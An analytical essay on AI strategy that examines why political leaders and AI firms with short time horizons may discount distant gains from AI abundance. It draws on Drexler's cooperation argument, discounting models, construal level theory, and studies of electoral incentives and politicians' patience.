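# Short time horizons of political leaders and AI firms, and the discounting of distant gains from AI

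## What is the distant payoff, and why does its date matter?

Several writers on AI strategy think advanced AI could one day bring AI abundance, a rise in total wealth so large that every rival could end up far better off than it is today. If they are right, the governments and companies competing over AI have a strong reason to share that wealth rather than fight over it. Today, however, these rivals can get only a near-term position, meaning a lead over others in capability, market share, revenue or military power that they can hold now or soon.

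Which of the two wins out depends partly on a decision-maker's time horizon, which is how far ahead that person looks and how much weight they give later outcomes. Discounting a payoff means giving it less weight because it comes later. The time horizons of political leaders and the heads of AI firms matter most here. Before AI abundance arrives, political leaders may lose office, and the heads of AI firms may lose their posts or run out of money.

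The near-term prize looks large to those who pursue it. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports the conventional wisdom that the AI arms race could have a winner as early as 2030. It also cites the second Trump administration's National Security Strategy, which states that AI "will decide the future of military power". Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues instead that going fast is not clearly good for those who do it, even on selfish grounds. But leaders act on the prize they believe in, so anyone arguing for restraint has to contend with that belief.

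### Drexler's argument in numbers

The researcher Eric Drexler has made the fullest attempt to show that abundance would change what rivals want. He set out the argument in three steps in a 2018 conference talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and returned to it in a 2024 essay of the same title. The title alludes to what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

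If two parties, A and B, each hold half of a fixed total, whatever one gains the other must lose, so their interests conflict directly. If the total rises by 50%, both can gain, but B would be much worse off than at the start if A took 90%, so they still have a lot to fight over. If the total rises 1,000-fold, A could take 90% and B would still hold 200 times what it began with.

Drexler values these holdings by logarithmic utility, so every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. He makes the comparison with diagrams, but the gains can also be calculated. A party's gain is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new holdings to its old ones. An equal share of the 1,000-fold total multiplies A's holdings by 1,000, which is worth ln 1,000 = 6.91. Taking 90% multiplies them by 1,800, which is worth ln 1,800 =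 7.50, only 0.59 more.

| Total resources | Gain from an equal share | Gain from taking 90% | Extra from greed | Change for the rival left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| Up by 50% | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.59 | −1.20 |
| Up 1,000-fold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 0.59 | +5.30 |

Taking 90% rather than 50% adds the same value on every row, because a logarithm depends only on ratios and 90% is always 1.8 times 50%. A larger total therefore doesn't reduce the gain from greed itself, but it does increase how much else the greedy party puts at risk. For that risk to deter greed, Drexler also needs the premise that attempts to take nearly everything provoke conflict.

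Suppose a failed grab leaves A with only what it has today. With a 50% rise, A should try for 90% if its chance of success is better than about 41% (0.41 divided by 0.99). With a 1,000-fold rise, its chance must be better than 92%. This higher threshold is the change in incentives that Drexler wants.

But if the loser of the struggle still gets a tenth of whatever total exists, the chance that A needs is 73% on every row of the table, whatever the size of the expansion. The argument therefore depends on conflict endangering the expansion, as a war between great powers might. Drexler does mention that conflict could cause global destruction. His argument is much weaker where rivals can struggle over shares without putting the growth at risk, as two companies in one market often can. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes the related point that abundance after AGI (artificial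 general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) would still be finite, so some process would still have to allocate it.

The conclusion also depends on the choice of utility function. Drexler concedes that the logarithm is a poor guide across such large differences in wealth, since most people would care far more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a fortune, but this error, if anything, makes his conclusion too cautious. The conclusion is weaker for actors who value large gains more than the logarithm implies. If A valued every unit of wealth equally, it would gamble on the 1,000-fold total at any chance above 56%. Some of what rivals want also does not grow with wealth. Drexler thinks that abundance could soften competition over status to some degree, because large differences in wealth could persist while everyone lived well, but he calls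 the value that people place on power over others "problematic".

### The conditions on the argument

Two conditions in the 2024 essay bear on timing. The prospects must be "understood in advance", and decision-makers must face what is effectively a single decision about a large expansion. Drexler says a series of incremental decisions is not the same.

A 1,000-fold rise in wealth is about ten doublings. Suppose A considers them one at a time and never looks past the next. An equal share of a doubled total is worth 0.69 to A, and 90% of it is worth 1.28, so taking the larger share nearly doubles A's gain. A then needs only a 54% chance of success to make the grab worthwhile, compared with 92% when it considers the whole expansion at once. The final wealth is the same in both cases, so the lower threshold comes entirely from A's shorter horizon.

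This is why Drexler places the expansion within the "decision-making time horizon" of the people making the choice. He notes that nothing in economic history has met this condition. At 3.5% a year, his figure for typical world growth, the total takes about 12 years to rise by half and about 200 years to rise 1,000-fold. A head of government who looks four years ahead and assumes ordinary growth expects a total only 15% larger than today's. An equal share of that is worth 0.14, while greed still adds 0.59, more than four times as much. Drexler's first step, which assumes a fixed total, therefore describes that leader's situation fairly well.

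The gains from AI might come quickly once they begin. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), Shulman expects output to double every few months once cheap, superhuman AI and robots can build more of themselves. If each doubling took three months, ten would take two and a half years. Economists object that, among other things, robots are hard to manufacture and intelligence has diminishing returns. Even if Shulman is right about the pace, the wait before the expansion begins could be long. A leader who is sure of the expansion but not of its date may still expect to be out of office when it comes.

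### Costs now, gains later

A government that shows restraint by slowing a military programme or admitting foreign inspectors gives something up this year, and so does a firm that delays a product. The gain from sharing abundance comes later, perhaps much later. Drexler's A and B can be individuals, corporations or states, and he treats each as a single actor that will still be there to receive the gain. States usually last that long, but the people who decide on their behalf often don't stay in their jobs long enough.

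*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful scenarios, comes close to this objection. It lists among the assumptions behind abundance-led cooperation that the expansion must be credible enough for actors to count it in present decisions. It also raises the question of what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives, and suggests that this interval may be the most dangerous of all. These concerns are mainly about whether actors believe abundance will come. But a leader who is certain of it may still care little because it will come in a successor's time. Better forecasts would help with doubt but not with this indifference, and might make the indifference worse if the forecast date turned out to be distant.

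In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), published in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, Drexler proposes that governments keep competing in the near term, prepare contingency plans, and pivot to cooperation "late in the game", when mounting risks have broken the old consensus. He regards a call to reverse current trends as unrealistic. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), also in the newsletter, confirms that this late pivot is compatible with arms racing in the near and medium term.

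Starting with studies and unofficial talks between experts suits short political horizons because it requires leaders to give up almost nothing now. It leaves the hard choice to whoever holds office when the gain is close enough to matter to them. But a good bargain may no longer be available by then.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. In its main example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let one side take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. With logarithmic utility, each side would value that gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would guarantee each 5,000. Both should want the deal, and after each gets the 100 units that match the gamble's value,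 9,800 remain to bargain over.

That surplus depends on neither side knowing who would win. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the surplus falls to 6,016 units, and at 99% it falls to 879. The side that expects to win demands nearly everything, and a deal can offer it little more. Forethought shows that, under its assumptions, the expected surplus can only shrink over time, so rivals must make such deals early or not at all.

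The late pivot makes this a problem. The best time to strike the bargain is when nobody knows who is ahead. That is also likely to be when abundance is furthest away and leaders with short horizons care about it least. By the time abundance is near enough to hold their attention, one side may be confident of winning.

In Forethought's comparison, the 10,000 units that a winner might seize arrive no sooner than the 5,000 that a deal would guarantee. A leader who cares little about distant gains should therefore care little about either, so delay alone doesn't undermine the comparison. A short horizon matters more for the deal's burdens in the meantime, such as slower development or intrusive monitoring, and for any benefits a lead brings along the way. Forethought's example omits these interim effects, but its discussion of enforcement does consider patience. In one proposal, the two powers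 grow in step and retaliate against small violations, which works only if both are "patient enough to care about future cooperation".

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, makes a more direct challenge by arguing that time horizons don't matter. It compares AI with overfishing. In the short run, each fleet does best by overfishing whatever the others do, even though all of them end up worse off (a Prisoner's Dilemma). In the long run, overfishing empties the sea, so shared restraint becomes each fleet's best outcome and patience helps. The post argues that AGI is different because the gain from defecting does not run out, the race may happen only once, and rivals cannot easily see one another's progress. On this view, each side prefers winning alone to mutual safety at every date, so "no shift in time horizon changes this".

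The post is right that longer horizons do not automatically produce cooperation, but it only ranks the outcomes and does not show how far apart they are. *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), another of Drexler's essays, also ranks winning alone ahead of cooperation, but only slightly, with 100 for the winner and 95 for each side if both cooperate. The loser gets −100, and if both sides seek domination, each could get anything between those extremes. If that last outcome averages zero, and a failed attempt to win alone leads to it, then an attempt has a higher expected score than cooperation only if its chance of success is above 95%. The dispute therefore depends on whether one side could win before the other could respond. The post treats this as likely enough to be the working assumption, although it acknowledges that the prize may be illusory, since a developer in a hurry is more likely to lose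 control of what it builds.

Drexler lists three obstacles to cooperation in that essay: ignorance of what is feasible, institutions organised around winning, and fear that the other side will cheat. He does not include impatience, yet a president who faced none of these obstacles and agreed with every number in the table could still prefer a lead this year to a share of abundance that would arrive under a successor.

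## How does a payoff lose weight as it moves further off?

A president might accept the case for AI abundance and still prefer a lead this year for several reasons. The president might be impatient and want good things sooner, or might expect to lose office before the payoff comes. Expecting to lose office matters only if the president also cares less about what happens afterwards, which is a separate reason. Some leaders never look that far ahead, so they leave abundance out of the comparison however patient they are.

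Economists distinguished most of these causes long ago and later merged them again. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the subject back to the Scottish economist John Rae, writing in 1834. Rae thought that the wish to leave something to others and self-restraint led people to provide for the future, while the uncertainty of life and the excitement of a pleasure within reach worked against it. "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals," he wrote, because they might not live to enjoy their savings. A leader with an insecure post is in much the same position as these sailors, and a leader who cares about the country after leaving office has something like the wish to leave something to others that Rae described.

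In 1937 the American economist Paul Samuelson combined the various motives for caring less about later payoffs into a single number, the discount rate. In his model a payoff loses the same fraction of its weight with each year of delay. At a discount rate of 5.3% a year, for example, each year of delay multiplies the payoff's weight by 0.95, which is called the discount factor. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way, but the model was simple and economists adopted it quickly. Frederick and colleagues want to separate these motives again. They use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, and "time preference" only for impatience itself.

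Rae's list leaves out the leader who doesn't look ahead. Weber and Johnson (2016), in *Can we think of the future?*, call this problem "cognitive myopia". People have limited attention and give it to immediate goals first. On their account, a person choosing between a reward now and a larger one later starts by thinking of reasons to take the reward now, and those reasons make it harder to think of reasons to wait. In one of their experiments, people told to list the reasons for waiting first discounted the later reward much less. Some apparent impatience therefore comes from the order in which people think of things. Changing the agenda might correct that, but it wouldn't change the mind of a leader who has considered the distant payoff and doesn't care about it.

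### Tenure and legacy in one formula

A short formula combines impatience, insecurity and indifference. For a payoff that will arrive t years from now:

weight = d^t × (s^t + (1 − s^t) × k)

The discount factor d is the weight a leader gives to a payoff one year away when certain to be in post when it comes, so d^t measures impatience alone. The survival rate s is the yearly chance of keeping the post, so s^t is the chance of still holding it after t years. A leader still in post counts the payoff in full, but one who has left, with probability 1 − s^t, counts it only at the legacy weight k. This weight runs from 0, for someone indifferent to whatever follows, to 1, for someone who cares just as much out of office as in it. The formula leaves out doubt about whether the payoff will come at all, which belongs in the estimate of its probability. A leader who never looks past a certain date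 gives zero weight to anything beyond it.

If k is 1, the part in brackets always equals 1, and security of tenure makes no difference. If k is 0, the weight shrinks to (d × s)^t. With d = 0.95 and s = 0.80, each year of delay then removes 24% of the remaining weight. Someone who fitted a single discount rate to this leader's choices would get about 32% a year and might conclude that the leader was extremely impatient. Impatience alone would produce a rate of about 5%, and the rest comes from the risk of losing the job.

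The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that racing raises a state's share of today's economy from 50% to 60% but cuts the chance of shared abundance by 10 percentage points. On the logarithmic scale that Drexler uses, the larger share is worth ln 1.2 = 0.18, and the state gets it now. An equal share of a 1,000-fold expansion is worth ln 1,000 = 6.91, so the expected loss is 0.69, which comes at the date when abundance would have arrived. Racing is the better choice if the state gives that later loss a weight below 0.18/0.69 = 0.26.

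The number of years it takes for the weight to fall that far depends on the leader. The table shows how many years away the payoff must be before racing becomes worthwhile, with d held at 0.95.

| Legacy weight (k) | Insecure leader (s = 0.80) | Secure leader (s = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 13.0 |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | 13.4 | 18.8 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

An insecure leader who cares nothing about what happens after leaving power will race if abundance is more than about five years away. A secure leader who is equally indifferent will race only if the wait exceeds 13 years. Caring more about what happens afterwards has much the same effect as becoming more secure. If the insecure leader's k, which measures that concern, rises from 0 to 0.5, a payoff ten years away has a weight of 0.33. That is still above the threshold for holding back, and the leader will race only if the wait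 exceeds 13.4 years.

A survival rate of 0.80 means about five more years in the post on average, and 0.95 means about twenty. In this example, quadrupling expected tenure encourages slightly less restraint than having a leader care half as much about events after leaving office as about events in office. Concern for legacy can therefore matter as much as tenure, and long constitutional terms don't guarantee leaders who care what happens after they leave.

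Removing impatience altogether, by setting d to 1, would extend the limit for the leader in the top left of the table from 4.9 years to only 6.0. The effect is much larger for an insecure leader with k at 0.5. Without impatience, the weight would never fall below 0.5, so this leader would hold back however long the wait.

The size of the damage also matters. If racing cut the chance of abundance by 30 points rather than 10, the insecure and indifferent leader would hold back if abundance were up to about nine years away. Tripling the damage extends that limit by only four years, because the weight given to a payoff falls by a constant proportion with each year of delay. If racing cut the chance by less than about 2.6 points, it would be the better choice even for a leader who gave the future full weight. Two governments with identical horizons can therefore choose differently because they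 disagree about how dangerous the race is.

The formula also holds the survival rate fixed, but a leader may race in order to stay in office if voters or generals punish leaders who fall behind. The lead then brings a personal benefit on top of the 0.18, and the table overstates how long such a leader would hold back.

### Preferences that reverse as the date approaches

With a constant discount rate, a person who prefers the later of two payoffs keeps preferring it as both come closer. Cheung (2024) notes that under any other form of discounting, preferences may change as time passes, even if the person learns nothing new. Psychologists usually describe the alternative as hyperbolic discounting, which is steep for short delays and nearly flat for long ones. In a common version, the weight of a payoff t years away is 1/(1 + αt), where a larger α means steeper discounting.

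A hypothetical government with α = 0.5 must choose between a lead worth 10 and a share of abundance worth 20 that arrives five years later. When the lead is ten years away, it is worth 10/6 = 1.7 today and the share of abundance is worth 20/8.5 = 2.4, so the government prefers to wait for abundance. When the lead is available at once, it is worth 10 and the share of abundance is worth 20/3.5 = 5.7, so the government takes the lead. Its preference switches when the lead is three years away. With a constant discount factor of 0.95, the later payoff would be worth about 1.5 times the earlier one at every distance, so the preference would never switch. A government that discounts hyperbolically could therefore sincerely promise restraint ten years ahead and then break its promise when the lead became available.

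People in experiments do reverse their preferences in this way. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, a 1995 experiment with 36 people, 34 switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both drew near. Frederick and colleagues also describe an older study by the economist Richard Thaler, who asked people how much money they would need later to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345% over the month, 120% over the year and 19% over the ten years.

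Political scientists had mostly used the constant-rate model, but Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, applied quasi-hyperbolic discounting to rivals who repeatedly face the same Prisoner's Dilemma. This model cuts the value of all delayed payoffs once, then discounts them further at a constant rate. They concluded that people who discount this way find cooperation harder to sustain than the political scientist Robert Axelrod had suggested in his work on repeated games.

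In a textbook version of the game, each side scores 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A side that defects against a cooperator scores 5, but one defection ends cooperation for good. Suppose each side discounts at a constant rate, so that each round is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Cooperation is then worthwhile if that fraction is at least 0.50. If both sides also halve the value of all later rounds, the fraction has to be at least 0.67.

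It is doubtful how far this evidence applies to AI, because the steep part of the curve covers such short delays. Frederick and colleagues plotted discount factors from many studies against the length of the delay and found that discounting became milder as delays grew. When they excluded studies with delays of a year or less, the correlation between discount factor and delay almost disappeared. A leader comparing this year with next may discount hyperbolically, but there is little sign in these data that the same happens when comparing 2035 with 2040.

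Even the short-run pattern may partly reflect how researchers ask the question. The psychologist Daniel Read found that people discounted more in total over three consecutive eight-month periods than over the same 24 months treated as one period, and their rates did not fall from the first short period to the last. In a working paper that used real payments and two representative samples, Dohmen and co-authors found declining discount rates with the usual design, but constant or rising rates with others. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice Reversal without Temptation*, followed the same people over several dates and saw widespread changes of mind that neither constant nor hyperbolic discounting could explain. So people do reverse their choices, but hyperbolic discounting may not cause all of these reversals.

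The risk of losing office can also make a leader's preferences reverse, even if the leader's impatience is constant, as it is for the insecure leader with k = 0.5. A one-year delay that starts today cuts a payoff's weight by 14.5%, because this leader has a one in five chance of losing the post in the meantime. A one-year delay that starts in twenty years cuts it by only about 5%, because someone else will almost certainly hold the post by then, with or without the delay. The leader would therefore take 100 today over 110 next year, but would choose 110 in 21 years over 100 in 20. This makes a leader's support for rules that bind only later governments very weak evidence of what that leader would give up now.

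People discount small sums more steeply than large ones. In Thaler's study, they treated $60 in a year as equal to $15 now, but needed only $4,000 in a year to match $3,000 now, which implies discount rates of 139% and 29%. This might favour AI abundance, which would be an enormous gain, but a result about a few thousand dollars may not hold for the wealth of a country. People also discount gains more steeply than losses. A warning about a future disaster may therefore hold more weight over a long delay than a promise of future plenty, even when the amounts at stake are the same.

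How much people discount a delayed payoff also depends on when they expected to receive it. In a 1988 experiment by George Loewenstein, people who did not expect a video recorder for another year would pay an average of $54 to have it at once. Those who thought they were about to receive one demanded $126 to wait a year. Similarly, a firm that has already scheduled a product launch could ask for much more to postpone it than it would have paid to bring it forward.

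None of these experiments provides a value of d for a head of government. Frederick and colleagues found "spectacular variation" in estimated discount rates, both across and within studies. Most of the experiments also asked people about their own money. A president deciding on a military programme spends other people's money and listens to advisers, so the laboratory findings are a better guide to which mistakes are possible than to how large they will be.

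### Construal level theory

Another line of research concerns how people picture a distant payoff. Construal level theory holds that people think about far-off events abstractly and near ones concretely. A year before a wedding, a guest thinks about the couple and the celebration, but the day before, the guest is more likely to think about clothes and the journey from the hotel.

Desirability is how good an outcome would be, and feasibility is how hard it would be to bring about. Because desirability concerns the purpose of an action and feasibility concerns the means, desirability should, according to the theory, dominate decisions while an event is remote, and feasibility should matter more as it gets closer. The theory therefore predicts that people will be optimistic about a distant prize but prepare poorly for it. A leader would easily imagine cheap energy and cured diseases, but would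 give little thought to how rivals might divide the gains or check that the other side was keeping its promises. The leader would notice those problems late, with less time to solve them.

The psychologists Liberman and Trope published the founding experiments in 1998. In the first, 32 people imagined doing 19 everyday things, such as locking a door, either tomorrow or next year. For each, they chose between a concrete description (putting a key in the lock) and an abstract one (securing the house). Those who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. With so few people, though, the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.18 to 1.66.

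Two of their other studies are closer to political decisions. In Study 4, students made a real choice among academic assignments that differed in how interesting and how difficult they were. Interest influenced their choices more when the assignment was far off, and difficulty influenced them more when it was near. In Study 5, people planned for the distant future according to what they found desirable, and considered the limits on their time less than when they planned for the near future.

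Hundreds of studies followed. *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and Kochersberger, 2015) pooled the experiments to that date and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on both abstract thinking and the judgements that were supposed to follow from it. But published studies can overstate an effect, because journals tend to print the experiments that find one.

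The largest check so far suggests the effect is much weaker. For *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues recruited 11,775 participants through 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions, and gave 2,941 of them the first experiment from 1998. People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, against 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow. That difference, 0.08 standard deviations, is less than a tenth of the original estimate. An experimenter would need almost 5,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. The team also tested distance in space, social distance and likelihood, and none produced the predicted effect.

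*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, attributes the study's results to the way the laboratories ran it, citing inattentive participants, people answering in a language that was not their own, and translations that changed the meaning of the questions. It also presents a reanalysis and a new experiment, and both show an effect of distance in time.

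Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate stayed at 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues removed the 21% of participants in the time experiment who had failed a comprehension check. A more serious flaw in the measure is that independent raters found the abstract descriptions more pleasant than the concrete ones, so a preference for "securing the house" may have little to do with abstraction. In a model that accounted for pleasantness, imagining next year raised the odds of an abstract answer by about a quarter when the two descriptions were equally pleasant. Distance in time may therefore have some effect, as the theory predicts, but a much smaller one than the early experiments implied.

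An earlier preregistered experiment, *Does Temporal Distance Influence Abstraction* (2021), compared one day ahead with one year ahead and found an effect in the expected direction that was also far smaller than the original. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a project presented at a psychology conference, repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate.

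Some of these checks are more relevant to political leaders than others. Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance makes people think abstractly, and left out experiments on desirability and feasibility because they regard those as measuring a further consequence of abstract thinking. The prediction about optimism and poor preparation could in principle still hold for some other reason. But it loses much of its support if distance barely changes how abstractly people think, and the failures found in the audit leave little reason to trust individual findings from this literature until someone has repeated them on a large scale.

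The prediction is also hard to test by watching leaders. A president who praises AI abundance and spends nothing to prepare for it fits construal level theory, but also fits the weight formula with a low k and an insecure post, since a speech costs little and preparation uses up this year's money. The two explanations differ on whether the president knows what preparation would involve. Under construal level theory, the practical difficulties have not come to mind, so a detailed briefing might change the decision. Under the weight formula, the president could already list the difficulties and would still leave them to a successor.

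## Do elections make governments neglect the future?

Under the weight formula, leaders who expect to lose office soon and care little about what follows give AI abundance almost no weight. Many leaders do hold power only briefly. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza's *Introducing Archigos* records who actually ruled each of 188 countries between 1875 and 2004, counting the prime minister in parliamentary systems and the president in presidential ones. The average leader lasted 1,523 days, a little over four years, but half lasted no more than 729 days, about two years. One in twenty left within three weeks, and one in twenty stayed for more than 16 years.

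If every leader had the same chance of staying in office each year, an average tenure of just over four years would imply a yearly survival rate of about 0.76. In the earlier racing example, a leader with that rate and no concern for legacy would hold back only if abundance were less than about four years away.

Some leaders are far more secure than this. The 5% who stayed for more than 16 years account for at least 19% of the total time leaders in the dataset spent in power. A government negotiating with a rival is therefore more likely to face a long-serving ruler than their share of leaders implies. Many of the longest-serving leaders have removed limits on their own power. Leaders who did so illegally while in office, which political scientists call an autocoup, lasted an average of 10.8 more years, according to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, a dissertation chapter.

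### The political business cycle

Elections might shorten horizons even for leaders who expect to win them. In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus described how a government would manage the economy if it cared only about votes and if voters remembered recent events best. His model relies on a short-run trade-off between unemployment and inflation. When a government spends more or makes credit cheaper, unemployment falls fairly soon, but inflation takes longer to build because firms and workers raise prices and wages further once they expect higher inflation.

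A government that wants votes stimulates the economy shortly before an election, while inflation is still low. The resulting inflation arrives after the vote. The government then lets unemployment rise to bring inflation down, and does this early in the term so that voters have time to forget. As the next election approaches, it stimulates the economy again.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a stimulus benefits voters by 1 in the year it happens and harms them by 1.2 the year after. Voters give full weight to the election year, and each earlier year counts half as much as the year after it. A stimulus in the third year of a four-year term then gains the government 0.5 in support and loses it 1.2. A stimulus in the fourth year gains it 1, and the harm comes in the first year of the next term. That year counts for only an eighth by the following election, so the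 government loses only 0.15.

Even a government that cared equally about both elections would gain 0.85, while voters would lose 0.2 each time. The politicians in this example are perfectly patient, and the problem comes from the voters' short memories. A longer term would make the temptation less frequent but would not remove it.

The trick works less well if firms and workers expect it, because they can raise prices and wages in advance. The evidence also points to a cycle in government budgets rather than in the whole economy, and researchers link it most strongly to taxes and direct payments to citizens. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, note that much indirect evidence from national budgets and similar outcomes suggests politicians respond to electoral incentives. But a government can time a tax cut for an election and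 still invest for the long term, so a budget cycle is weak evidence that it neglects distant gains.

### What voters reward

Spending on natural disasters offers a more direct test, because governments can pay for protection beforehand or relief afterwards. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined federal spending, disaster damage and votes in US counties over the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and accounted for national swings in each election.

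Preparedness was a very good investment. Each dollar spent on it, for example on flood control, prevented an estimated $7.37 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. The margin of error on the first figure runs from about $1.60 to $13, so even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. These are averages, and an extra dollar might prevent less damage if governments had already funded the most urgent projects.

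Voters rewarded disaster relief spending, but preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

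About half of the benefit from preparedness came within one election cycle, so a government didn't need an especially long horizon to find it worthwhile. But voters didn't reward governments for preventing damage. An AI policy that prevents a disaster could also go unrewarded, since voters cannot see what would have happened without it.

Despite their paper's title, Healy and Malhotra doubt that shortsightedness explains the result. When they counted only spending in the year before an election, they found effects similar to those for the full three years. That test is better evidence of how far back voters look than of how far ahead they look. More tellingly, voters did not reward even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which suggests that confusion over which president deserved the credit was not the main problem.

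Their preferred explanation is that most relief goes directly to individuals, such as farmers who have lost crops, while most preparedness spending pays for things that a whole community shares. The table converts their estimates into the change in vote share when each type of spending rises from $1 to $10 per person.

| Type of spending | Change in vote share (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
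| Relief paid to individuals | +0.89 | +0.46 to +1.32 |
| Relief for the community | −0.09 | −0.62 to +0.45 |
| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.22 | −1.94 to +1.50 |
| Preparedness for the community | −0.17 | −0.46 to +0.12 |

Clearing debris after a storm helps people at once, yet voters did not clearly reward that either, so delay can't be the whole explanation. To separate the effect of delay from that of the form of spending, we would need to know whether voters reward preparedness money that goes to individuals. The estimated range for that kind of spending is so wide that it includes both a larger reward than the one for relief and a large penalty. The study is therefore good evidence that voters reward payments to themselves, but much weaker evidence that they disregard the future. A promise to share the wealth from AI might win more votes if people began to receive some of it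 early.

### Impatience or doubt?

Governments do sometimes impose costs on voters for later gains. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas cite the political scientist Alan Jacobs, who argued in 2011 that such choices are hard to explain with theories of extreme short-term bias. A government can raise a subsidy almost immediately, but training a skilled workforce or paying off a large debt takes time, and the government must accept the costs first.

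Voters may also be less impatient than they seem. They give less weight to policy benefits that arrive later, but experimental evidence suggests that much of this comes from doubt about whether the policy will work and whether later governments will keep to it. The same experiments provide little evidence that voters simply want benefits sooner.

The difference between doubt and impatience matters because a government can act to reduce doubt. It might put money into a fund that its successors could not easily raid, or deliver part of the benefit early as proof. Neither step would do much to win over voters who were merely impatient.

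Both kinds of doubt apply to AI abundance, since voters might question whether the technology will ever produce so much wealth and whether a future government would share it. A leader who asked them to accept a slower AI programme for the sake of abundance would need to address both doubts, and a technical forecast would help only with the first.

### Legislators near an election

Researchers can compare politicians with different term lengths in the US Congress. Members of the House of Representatives serve two years and senators serve six, but a third of senators come up for election every two years, so some senators are always as close to an election as House members are. Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2014), in *Policymakers’ Horizon and Trade Reforms*, examined votes on all the major bills to liberalise trade since the early 1970s.

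Senators were more likely than House members to support these bills, except for senators who faced election at the same time as the House. Senators differ from House members in other ways too. For example, they represent whole states, which usually have a wider mix of industries than a House district. But this is also true of senators near the end of their terms, whose support for the bills did not differ from that of House members. Conconi and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the two chambers to term length.

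It is less clear that the legislators were discounting a distant benefit. Freer trade tends to harm particular firms and workers, who know what they have lost, while its gains spread across many consumers. A senator might care a lot about the long-run gains and still avoid angering a local industry months before an election. AI restraint could create a similar imbalance if a few companies and their employees bore most of the losses.

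A president barred by a term limit from running again has no more votes to lose, unlike one facing an election, but will also be out of office when most long-term benefits arrive. Under the weight formula, such a president's willingness to invest in the distant future depends mainly on the legacy weight k. A final term could therefore produce either unusual restraint or indifference, depending on the president.

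### How patient are politicians?

Votes in a legislature reflect party pressure and bargaining as well as patience, so some researchers have asked politicians individually to choose between options. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas surveyed more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada between 2020 and 2022 and asked them to imagine a major bridge in very poor condition. They could patch it quickly and get another ten years of use, or spend five years building a new one that would last at least 60.

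Most politicians chose the new bridge, the long-term option, in every year of the survey. But they were sensitive to short-term disruption. After 2020 the researchers changed the question to describe long detours, serious congestion and frustrated residents during construction, and support fell by about 12 percentage points.

How soon the politicians faced election made no detectable difference. The estimated effect of an extra year before the next vote was close to zero and, if anything, the opposite of what the usual theory predicts. Comparing the same politicians at different distances from an election gave the same result.

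This result may not generalise far. Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so an approaching vote may not worry them much, whereas a president in a close race may respond very differently. The effect could also appear only in the last weeks of a campaign, which the survey could have missed because it measured the time to an election in years.

The politicians' beliefs about voters mattered more than the timing of elections. Asked whether voters focus on the short or the long term, 48% of the politicians leaned towards the short term and 35% towards the long term. Those who thought voters were short-sighted were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge. *Politicians’ Theories of Voting Behavior* (2025), a later article by the same three researchers and others, also treats such beliefs as an influence on which policies politicians prioritise.

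Causation may run the other way, since politicians who like long-term projects could persuade themselves that voters do too. But if politicians' beliefs about voters do drive their choices, some may be avoiding long-term policies that their voters would have accepted. Better evidence about what voters will tolerate could then change policy even if term lengths and the voters themselves stayed the same.

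Unlike the bridge question, *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared politicians with ordinary citizens, giving the same tasks to members of parliament and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In one task, people chose between a community centre in six months with a budget of $10 million and one in two years with a larger budget. The larger budget rose in steps from $11 million to $25 million, and the researchers recorded the amount at which each person first chose to wait.

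The politicians switched at an average of $14.31 million and the citizens at $14.63 million, according to the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*. The paper describes politicians' time preferences as distinct, but these averages are close and their margins of error overlap. In Canada, the politicians were somewhat more patient than the citizens. In Israel they seemed less patient, and in Belgium the two groups had the same average.

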